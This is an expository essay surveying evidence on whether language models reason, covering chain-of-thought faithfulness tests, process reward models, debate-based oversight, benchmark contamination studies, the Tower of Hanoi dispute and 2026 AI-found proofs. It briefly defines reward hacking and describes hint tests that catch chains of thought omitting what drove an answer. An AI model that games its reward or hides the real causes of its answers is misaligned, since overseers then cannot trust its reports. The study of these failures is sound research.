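# Do language models reason? The evidence from oversight, reward-model and chain-of-thought studies

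## What counts as reasoning, and the kinds of test

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Since the early 2020s, language models have solved mathematics problems, written software and argued for positions, often setting out intermediate steps. Researchers disagree about whether any of this is reasoning, and the disagreement has continued even as the models have improved. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note in *LeanPRM* that AI systems now write long and difficult proofs, some of which solve long-standing open problems. Both sides cite experiments, many of which were designed to answer some other question, such as how a person can supervise a model that is better than they are at the task. These experiments measure quite different things under the one word "reasoning".

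### Language models, chains of thought and reward models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, writes this as a function $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, where $x$ is the text so far, up to some maximum length, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. In the first stage of training, which produces a base model, developers adjust $\theta$ on a very large body of text so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probability.

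A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Take this word problem: a shop sells pens at 3 dollars and notebooks at 5 dollars; Maya buys ten items and pays 38 dollars; how many notebooks did she buy? A good chain of thought might observe that ten pens would cost 30 dollars, that Maya paid 8 dollars more than this, and that each notebook in place of a pen adds 2 dollars, so she bought 4 notebooks. Now suppose a model writes this instead:

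1. Maya bought 4 notebooks, which cost 4 × 5 = 20 dollars.
2. The pens therefore cost 38 − 20 = 18 dollars.
3. So the notebooks cost 38 − 18 = 20 dollars, and 20 ÷ 5 = 4. Maya bought 4 notebooks.

The answer is right, and every line is true of Maya's purchase. But the argument does not support the answer, because it assumes the 4 it is meant to establish, then subtracts from 38 twice to get back to it. The same steps starting from 6 would give 30, 8, 30 and 6 again. The argument never uses the price of a pen or the number of items, and without them the problem has no single answer.

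Written steps can contribute to a model's answer, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. A model with room to write can therefore do more computing before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a model without this kind of room to a student who fails to solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper.

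A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer, such as comparing a number with a reference solution. The name "reasoning model" describes how the model was trained and the format of its output. Højer objects to the name because "reasoning" has come to describe how the text looks, regardless of the process that produced it.

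Where no automatic check exists, developers can use a reward model, a learned function that takes a problem and a response and returns a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score the whole response, from process reward models, which score each step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that in training with an outcome score, every token before the last gets zero reward, which makes it hard to tell which steps deserve credit. A preference model is a reward model that learns from pairs of responses to predict which response people prefer. Developers can use any of these scores to train another model or choose among its answers, but all of them are open to reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting errors in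 the scoring instead of doing the task better.

Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger model's work accurately. In 2016, Amodei and others defined it instead as the problem of making a limited amount of human oversight go far enough, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) repeats this older definition. One scalable oversight method is debate, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as two models arguing for opposing answers before a judge, the person or model that decides between them. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single model argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. In a debate over the shop problem, one model might argue for 4 and the other for 5, before a judge who cannot do the algebra. The experimenter then counts how often the judge ends on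 the right answer, so the test measures the models' reasoning only through its effect on the judge.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The model reasons" can make at least four claims.

1. The model solves problems that it has not seen before (the problem-solving claim).
2. The intermediate steps that it writes produce its answer (the dependence claim).
3. It can tell a valid inference from an invalid one (the validity claim).
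4. It reports truly what moved it to its answer (the faithfulness claim).

The obvious way to test problem-solving is to set problems and check the answers. To guard against problems that were already in the training text, a researcher might change the prices in the shop problem, or add the price of an eraser that nobody buys. Maya's circular solution earns full marks on such a test because only her answer, 4, is graded.

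To measure causal dependence, the degree to which a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, a researcher alters the chain of thought partway through, lets the model continue, and checks whether the answer changes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes prompts for two such alterations. In one, a second model rewords the reasoning while keeping all of its information. In the other, the second model supplies a plausible but wrong next step. If the content of the steps drives the answer, rewording should not change the answer, and the false step should make it wrong unless the model catches the error. In Maya's case, the researcher could change the first line to "6 notebooks". If the model then answers 6, its answer depends on the written steps, though the argument is as circular as before. If it still answers 4, it either noticed the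 substitution or got the number from somewhere other than the written steps. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, can help separate these cases, for instance by showing whether the 4 was already present before the first line.

To test the validity claim, researchers have the model grade arguments. They show it arguments they already know to be valid or invalid and ask it to pick out the bad step. Ideally, some of these arguments reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, and a dataset has been built for this purpose. A model that solves problems well may still fail this test. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, gives the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," and argues that a base model would continue with "Ann had lunch". That does not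 follow, since Sam may have cooked anyway. According to the paper, the same internal circuits also produce the valid conclusions in its other examples, as by-products of a search for plausible text. Conversely, many students can find the flaw in a proof they could never have written.

Faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought reports what led to the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 wording in one of its prompts, under which a faithful account "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The same prompt includes a warning against writing something that played no part in the answer or omitting something that did. A hint test looks for omissions. The researcher adds a cue to the prompt, such as a note that the answer is 5, and compares the result with a run without the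 note. If the model's answer changes from 4 to 5 and its chain of thought never mentions the note, the chain of thought has omitted a cause of the answer.

The vocabulary is not settled. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into causal relevance (changing a step changes the answer), causal dependence (the conclusion depends on the stated steps and not on some unstated factor), completeness (the text includes every critical cause) and soundness (the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning). They acknowledge that if a model reasons badly, a true account would show bad reasoning, but they still treat all four properties as jointly necessary. It seems better to leave soundness out, because if a model guessed 4 and then used circular reasoning to support the guess, Maya's three lines could be a fairly accurate record of a poor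 process.

Højer comes close to saying that a model could pass all four kinds of test and still not reason. Definitions in the literature speak of thinking "in a logical and systematic way", whereas training only pushes $\kappa_\theta$ towards the statistics of its data, and no rule of logic constrains it. Højer proposes two measures of how close a model comes to behaving logically. First, let $t$ be any rewriting of a text that preserves its logic, such as replacing notebooks with mugs throughout Maya's problem. The total variation distance between $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ and $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))$, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, should stay below some small $\epsilon_T$. Second, where $y$ follows from $x$ by a rule $r$, the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1-\delta_r$. For a perfect logician, both $\epsilon_T$ and $\delta_r$ would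 be zero. Because training guarantees neither, Højer argues for replacing "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistician's sense.

The argument from the form of the function proves less than it seems to. A program that solved Maya's equations exactly and printed the solution one token at a time would also be a function from bounded text to a distribution over next tokens. Whether a model reasons depends on which function training has found, and it takes experiments to find that out. Højer's two quantities would be useful in such experiments, although Højer holds that they would show only how stable the function is. Millière and Rathkopf warn against a related move they call mechanistic chauvinism, which is taking any difference from the human method as proof that the competence is not genuine. Their criterion is generality, so a general algorithm for adding counts as competence at addition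 even if no human adds that way, while a giant table of memorised sums does not.

### Competence and performance

An experiment records what a system does on one occasion, but claims about reasoning concern a lasting ability. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would mirror competence only in an ideal speaker with no lapses of memory or attention. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so the linguist has to infer from it the rules that the speaker has mastered. Chomsky added that speakers may be unaware of those rules and may describe their own competence wrongly.

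*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. A machine may behave as people do for different reasons, or it may have a similar underlying capacity but behave differently because something else interferes. Babies stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats without support, so they know something about gravity even though they clumsily drop their toys. Changing the test can also confirm a failure. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for English taught sign language to one named Nim, who learned words and short phrases but never the grammar.

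Millière and Rathkopf redefine performance and competence so that the distinction no longer depends on human knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while panic can stop a competent student from performing. They object that researchers studying language models use the distinction almost entirely to explain away successes, and seldom ask what might have masked an ability when a model fails. One possible obstacle is the answer format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions base models that cannot reply in the form a test requires but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities they give to alternative completions. Another obstacle is having to answer Maya's problem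 in a single token, with no room for steps.

If a defender can always blame a failure on some obstacle, no failure will ever count against the competence. The solution, as in the infant and chimpanzee studies, is to identify the obstacle, remove it and run the test again.

### Construct validity

A reasoning test may also measure something other than reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) addresses this problem in tests of personality and ability. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", such as proneness to anxiety. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is named after, and the question of construct validity arises whenever no single outside measure can settle whether it does.

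In their example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures anxiety proneness requires more evidence, because X might measure something else, such as academic ambition. The anxiety interpretation becomes more plausible if X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with how badly students think under painful electric shock, and the ambition interpretation becomes less plausible if X hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims. No single result validates the test, so the investigator has to look at the whole pattern, including which correlations are absent.

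The same logic applies to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematical reasoning as its example. If several benchmarks all measure this ability, their scores should agree to some degree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should also distinguish it from other abilities (discriminant validity). In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim based on the score. In GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems much like Maya's, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer.

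A model might produce a matching answer of "4" because it remembers a near-identical problem, because small whole numbers are good guesses in school exercises, or because it worked the problem out. Bean and colleagues suggest that a definition of a disputed term can at least rule some things out, and one of their examples is that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. Awkward new numbers would make both memory and guessing less likely to succeed, but would not show whether the written steps produced the answer. The four claims are separate constructs, so a test that is valid for one needs a separate defence before anyone uses it for another.

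### One circular solution under three checks

An answer check compares Maya's 4 with the reference 4 and records "correct". In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) could do this by matching strings, because every answer in GSM8K is an integer. When they train an outcome reward model, each step gets the same label as the final answer, so even the line that assumes the conclusion is labelled "correct". In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that this kind of grading misgrades solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning.

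Whether a step check catches the circular reasoning depends on the annotators' instructions. Uesato and colleagues ask annotators for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that a solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. Maya's first line is true, and a solver wouldn't have to undo it to reach 4, so an annotator who follows the rule literally could pass all three lines.

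Lightman and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a step must be reasonable as well as correct to get a positive label. A negative label means the step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral label covers ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Maya's first line could be labelled neutral or negative. The choice matters because their process reward model scores a solution by multiplying its probabilities that each step is correct. Three steps at 0.9 each give a score of about 0.73. If the first step were at 0.2 instead, the score would fall to about 0.16.

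Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues take the labels for their training data from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. A model writes each step both in English and in Lean's language, and the first step that fails on mathematical grounds takes every later step down with it. If the formal version of "Maya bought 4 notebooks" comes with no proof, all three lines count as incorrect. (A formal step that called an automatic solver might get through, since the statement does follow from the facts of the problem.)

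*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for process reward models, gives circular logic its own category. It defines circular logic as a form of redundancy in which the reasoning loops back to an earlier step, and classes it under simplicity rather than soundness. That definition fits the loops that *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) asks a model to insert into solutions, such as taking X = 5, doubling it to 10, then halving it to get 5 again. The detour there is merely redundant because an earlier step has already established the number, whereas in Maya's case nothing has established it. *R-PRM* (2025) describes the same category in terms of reintroduced conclusions, which is closer to Maya's case. The same three lines of school arithmetic can therefore be judged correct, redundant or wrong from the start, depending on which rule the checker applies.

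A preference comparison puts the circular solution beside another response and records only which one a person chose. The result depends on the other response. If it is the sound solution, a careful reader would probably reject the circular one, but a hurried reader might not notice the circularity. If it uses the right method but gets the last subtraction wrong and ends on 5, the circular solution may well win, and reasonably so if the reader wanted the correct number. As Liu and colleagues explain, the standard training objective for such pairs constrains only the difference between the two scores. If the circular solution wins the second comparison, training on that pair therefore pushes a preference model to score circular reasoning above a sound method with an arithmetic error. The pair doesn't show whether the reader chose the circular solution for its answer, its layout or its confident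 tone.

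## What solving problems shows

A right answer is evidence of reasoning only if the model could not have remembered it. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes benchmarks, their worked solutions and many school exercises that closely resemble them. Researchers call this overlap between training text and tests contamination. Much of the research on problem solving is about how much of a score contamination explains.

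### Changing the problem

The most direct remedy is to write new problems, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did for GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one with that number of steps, without help from any language model. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended solutions, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. After this check, a quality audit and a final selection to match the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained. The researchers kept the new set, GSM1k, private so that it would not leak into training text too.

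The comparison works only if the GSM1k problems are as hard as the GSM8K ones. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k identified the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets. If a model does clearly worse on GSM1k, the most likely reason is that it was trained on GSM8K or very similar problems.

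Some models did worse on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K, by up to 8%, and the Phi and Mistral families showed this gap at almost every size. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, though the correlation was loose ($r^2 = 0.36$). But even the contaminated models could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model whose score fell by 6%, still got more than half of GSM1k right, so its GSM8K score was inflated but reflected some real ability.

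The best models showed no gap. Their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. *DCR* (2025) estimates the contamination and lowers the model's score accordingly. For Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, it reports 36.1% contamination on GSM8K and an adjusted accuracy of only 38.0%. Unlike testing on fresh problems, this adjustment can't separate the problems a model remembered from those it had seen but could have solved anyway.

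They are expensive to write, however. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. In a template of Maya's shop problem, for example, the prices and the total would change but the answer would stay a whole number. This produced 50 exams of 100 questions each, which they gave to 25 models. Scores varied between exams by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was high compared with the model's scores on the 50 exams. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

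Mirzadeh and colleagues took this fragility as a sign that models cannot do "genuine logical reasoning" and instead reproduce steps from their training data. The spread between exams is weak evidence for that. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, or 4 points, so the best and worst of fifty exams would typically be about 18 points apart by luck alone. The real figure would be lower, because some questions are reliably easy. The drop in scores from the original questions is better evidence, but it is evidence of contamination, and GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

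Their experiment with irrelevant information is harder to explain away. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and the much weaker Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause mostly didn't help. These models had evidently learned to turn every number into an operation, which works on ordinary school exercises because they rarely include unnecessary numbers. A child might make the same mistake for the same reason, so it is clearer evidence of a bad habit than of a complete absence of reasoning.

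Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested for habits of this kind. They took the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition questions, and had twelve PhD students edit each one twice, changing as few words as possible. The simple edit left the usual method intact, while the hard edit made it fail. Both changed the answer, so a memorised answer would always be wrong. The checked set had 279 pairs, and the researchers tested 18 models on it without letting them run code. The table gives the percentage correct for five of the models.

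| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath-13B's results are an example of memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training portion but only 5% of those from the test portion. Changing the numbers in the problems was enough to make it fail, but made no difference to o1-mini's results.

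The fall on the hard edits is more difficult to interpret, because even a model with no memory of the originals would do worse on harder problems. Huang and colleagues therefore read the wrong solutions. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle must therefore present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

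Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to misapplied memorised methods. o1-mini missed about a fifth of the hard problems, so these methods account for perhaps 8 failures in every 100 hard problems. Misapplying memorised methods is a real weakness, but it explains less than half of each model's errors.

The models in these tests all date from the very start of 2025 or earlier, and the simple edits already had almost no measurable effect on o1-mini. Later work on problem solving has used longer puzzles and, since the summer of 2026, previously unsolved problems.

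### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. They chose puzzles partly because of contamination. People had done better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models had done worse, which suggested that the older questions had reached the training data. Puzzles also let the researchers raise the difficulty in small steps.

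In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so five discs need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks. The model had to write out every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a program then simulated the moves and failed the whole attempt if any move was illegal.

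Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, running 25 attempts per puzzle size. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond some size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight discs. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

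Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the experiment for the models' failures. One objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the program had been marking models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They pointed out that this barely changes the result, since most models were already failing at three pairs.

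Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of room. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens will hold the 4,095 moves for twelve discs but not the 8,191 for thirteen. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger sizes. But the collapse came at around eight discs, far below that limit. An early draft of Lawsen's reply had put the limit at six or seven, on the assumption that a model rewrites the whole list after every move. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected it. (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, a later paper from 2025, still gives a limit of seven or eight discs on the old assumption.)

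Lawsen's fallback argument was that models decide to stop early, and someone who reran the puzzle had seen a model write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues have a good answer. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list, but these lists contained illegal moves.

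Lawsen then tried removing the obstacle by asking models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran few trials. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could produce the program from memory, as Shojaee and colleagues point out when they explain why they allowed no tools. Listing the moves tests long, exact execution, and writing the program may test only recall, so neither task gives much evidence about whether a model can work out a new problem.

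The remaining question is why execution breaks down. Lawsen noted that small errors compound. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, its chance of a flawless solution is $0.99^{31} \approx 0.73$ for five discs, about 0.08 for eight and about 0.00003 for ten. On a graph of accuracy against discs, a constant error rate per move would look like a sudden collapse. Shojaee and colleagues tested a version of this idea by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token instead of sampling at random, and the collapse came one disc earlier, at eight. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but compounding errors could still be responsible, because the most probable token can be wrong.

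*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the slips explanation with a variant that rules out memorised solutions. The ten discs carry shuffled labels, and the prompt gives an explicit rule for which disc to move at each turn, so the model only has to follow the rule. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the paper's formula for accumulating small errors fits the decline well. But a constant error rate per move would not fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. It was almost perfect at five discs, and 95% accuracy over 31 moves would mean roughly one slip in 600 moves. At eight discs it went wrong within about 40 moves. Slips must therefore become much more frequent on larger puzzles, perhaps because the model keeps track less reliably once the list of moves gets long.

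*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two newer frontier models on circuit problems of adjustable depth. Without tools, the models still broke down at great depth, even though every request ran to completion. When they could write and run code, their accuracy per step fell much less. *LEAD* (2026) has the model write both the move and the resulting position, which distinguishes choosing a wrong move from choosing a right one and then recording the board incorrectly.

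In River Crossing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong by move 4 of 11 on the three-pair puzzle, far too early for output limits or accumulated slips to explain the failure. The puzzle also has a solution, so the model was not failing at an impossible task. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because they are rare on the web. The River Crossing result is the paper's best evidence that a reasoning model of early 2025 relied on familiarity, but it concerns one family of puzzles and falls well short of showing that such models cannot solve anything new.

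### Problems that nobody had solved

A stronger test of novelty is a problem with no known solution. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It addresses whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answers that it need not. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can form a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up until its speed becomes infinite in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's system also produced a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians were confident in the result because of that check.

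On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share solved completely at 63%, with special cases solved for another 27%. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, and the new proof shows that there are none with real part above 7/8. According to djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis itself on 20 November. By early December, djbinder adds, AI systems or people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

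A checked proof avoids both weaknesses of GSM8K scores. A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. GSM8K's graders look only at the final number, but Lean checks every step, so an argument that assumes its own conclusion, as Maya's does, would fail. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so a person has to read it. This is easy for the zeta function result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

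A problem listed as open may already have been solved. Thomas Bloom's website tracks the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some because people had found or verified solutions that were years old. A model that appears to solve an obscure Erdős problem may therefore be repeating a forgotten paper. That explanation is not credible for Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis, because any published proof would have been major news among mathematicians.

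Unpublished work is a more serious possibility. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been using Anthropic's models to pursue an approach devised by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and described in Scientific American. By 15 August they had proved blowup for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) covers the public dispute over who deserves credit for what. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Even if it did, the model could have absorbed only an approach, or part of one. OpenAI says that it contacted the pair because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and learned that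 their proof was for the Euler equations with an outside force.

New proofs reuse old techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. Sauer found this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer also observes that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply repeatedly. The models in *MATH-Perturb* had stored methods too, but often applied them to problems where those methods did not work. Choosing the right stored method for an unfamiliar problem is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning.

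Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as a process in which an agent uses logical steps to achieve a novel goal. They stressed novelty because it excludes memorised solutions. An original, machine-checked proof achieves a novel goal by logical steps, so it settles the problem-solving claim for the systems that produced these proofs, at least within mathematics. It leaves open whether the process that found the proof fits the definition, because Lean checks only the finished text and the search behind it may have looked quite different. Finding a proof also does not show that the model could spot a flaw in someone else's.

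These successes are compatible with the fact that frontier models broke down on long exact calculations earlier in the same year. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, so they did not have to carry out every calculation token by token. Human mathematicians also make arithmetic slips, which nobody takes as proof that they can't do mathematics.

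### How much of the success belongs to one model?

A group of about 10,000 agents, each a running copy of the model, found the Navier–Stokes proof, exchanging messages as they worked. This took about 88 hours and 130 billion tokens, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours on the Lean version. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios.

With that many attempts, a system can succeed even if its model rarely does. A model with one chance in a thousand of finding a proof would almost certainly find at least one in 10,000 independent tries. But many attempts alone aren't enough. A long proof involves thousands of choices, and even if each were only between two options, random guessing would be hopeless after a few dozen. The whole effort produced just under $2^{37}$ tokens, so even at one token per candidate it could not have covered every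 way of making 37 two-way choices. The model must have proposed steps that were far better than chance, and search then made its occasional success reliable.

OpenAI's staff also steered the search. They had separate groups of agents work on the versions of the problem that would prove smoothness and the versions that would disprove it. They added easier problems, including whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents over from the other prize problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had received such guidance. Partway through, the staff also replaced the model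 with a further-trained version. OpenAI, not the model, had decided to start the effort, after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved.

According to OpenAI, these interventions concern where to look and which partial results to share. A research supervisor gives similar help without getting credit for the student's whole proof. Still, the result is evidence about a system of agents, tools and staff, and it doesn't show that one copy of the model could do the same with one prompt.

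The October release is better evidence about what a single model can do. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of its results came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of the reasoning available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes effort used at least 6,500 times as many tokens. The zeta function result didn't follow the usual procedure and probably took far more than three hours.

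In the October release, the model attempted about 4,000 problems. The 372 results cover about 9% of them, and the complete solutions about 6%. Each success counts as evidence because a random text has practically no chance of being a proof, whereas random guessing on a multiple-choice exam would score higher than 9%. But the low rate shows that the model was unreliable, and anyone who gave it an open problem from the same list should have expected it to fail.

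Success rates also depend heavily on who picks the problems. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, with a total token cost of roughly $2,000, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A commentator at Understanding AI guessed that these ten were at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI had tried, and noted that AI systems had by then solved 3 of the 50 open problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. The benchmark was a fairer sample because its compilers had fixed the problems in advance.

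Most of the October results are general proofs, and Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21%. The distinction matters because sheer search helps most in finding counterexamples. A single case can disprove a universal claim, while a proof has to cover every case.

How the models found the proofs is much less clear. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October results, along with what it called reasoning traces, which Leech and colleagues describe as compressed summaries of the model's attempts. With only a summary, an outsider can't change a step and rerun the model, or compare what the model wrote with what it computed. There is one small clue from September, when the agents arrived at their Navier–Stokes argument before the Lean check began. Either they or the staff must already have judged it good enough to formalise. OpenAI doesn't say how many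 wrong arguments looked equally good at that stage.

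## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

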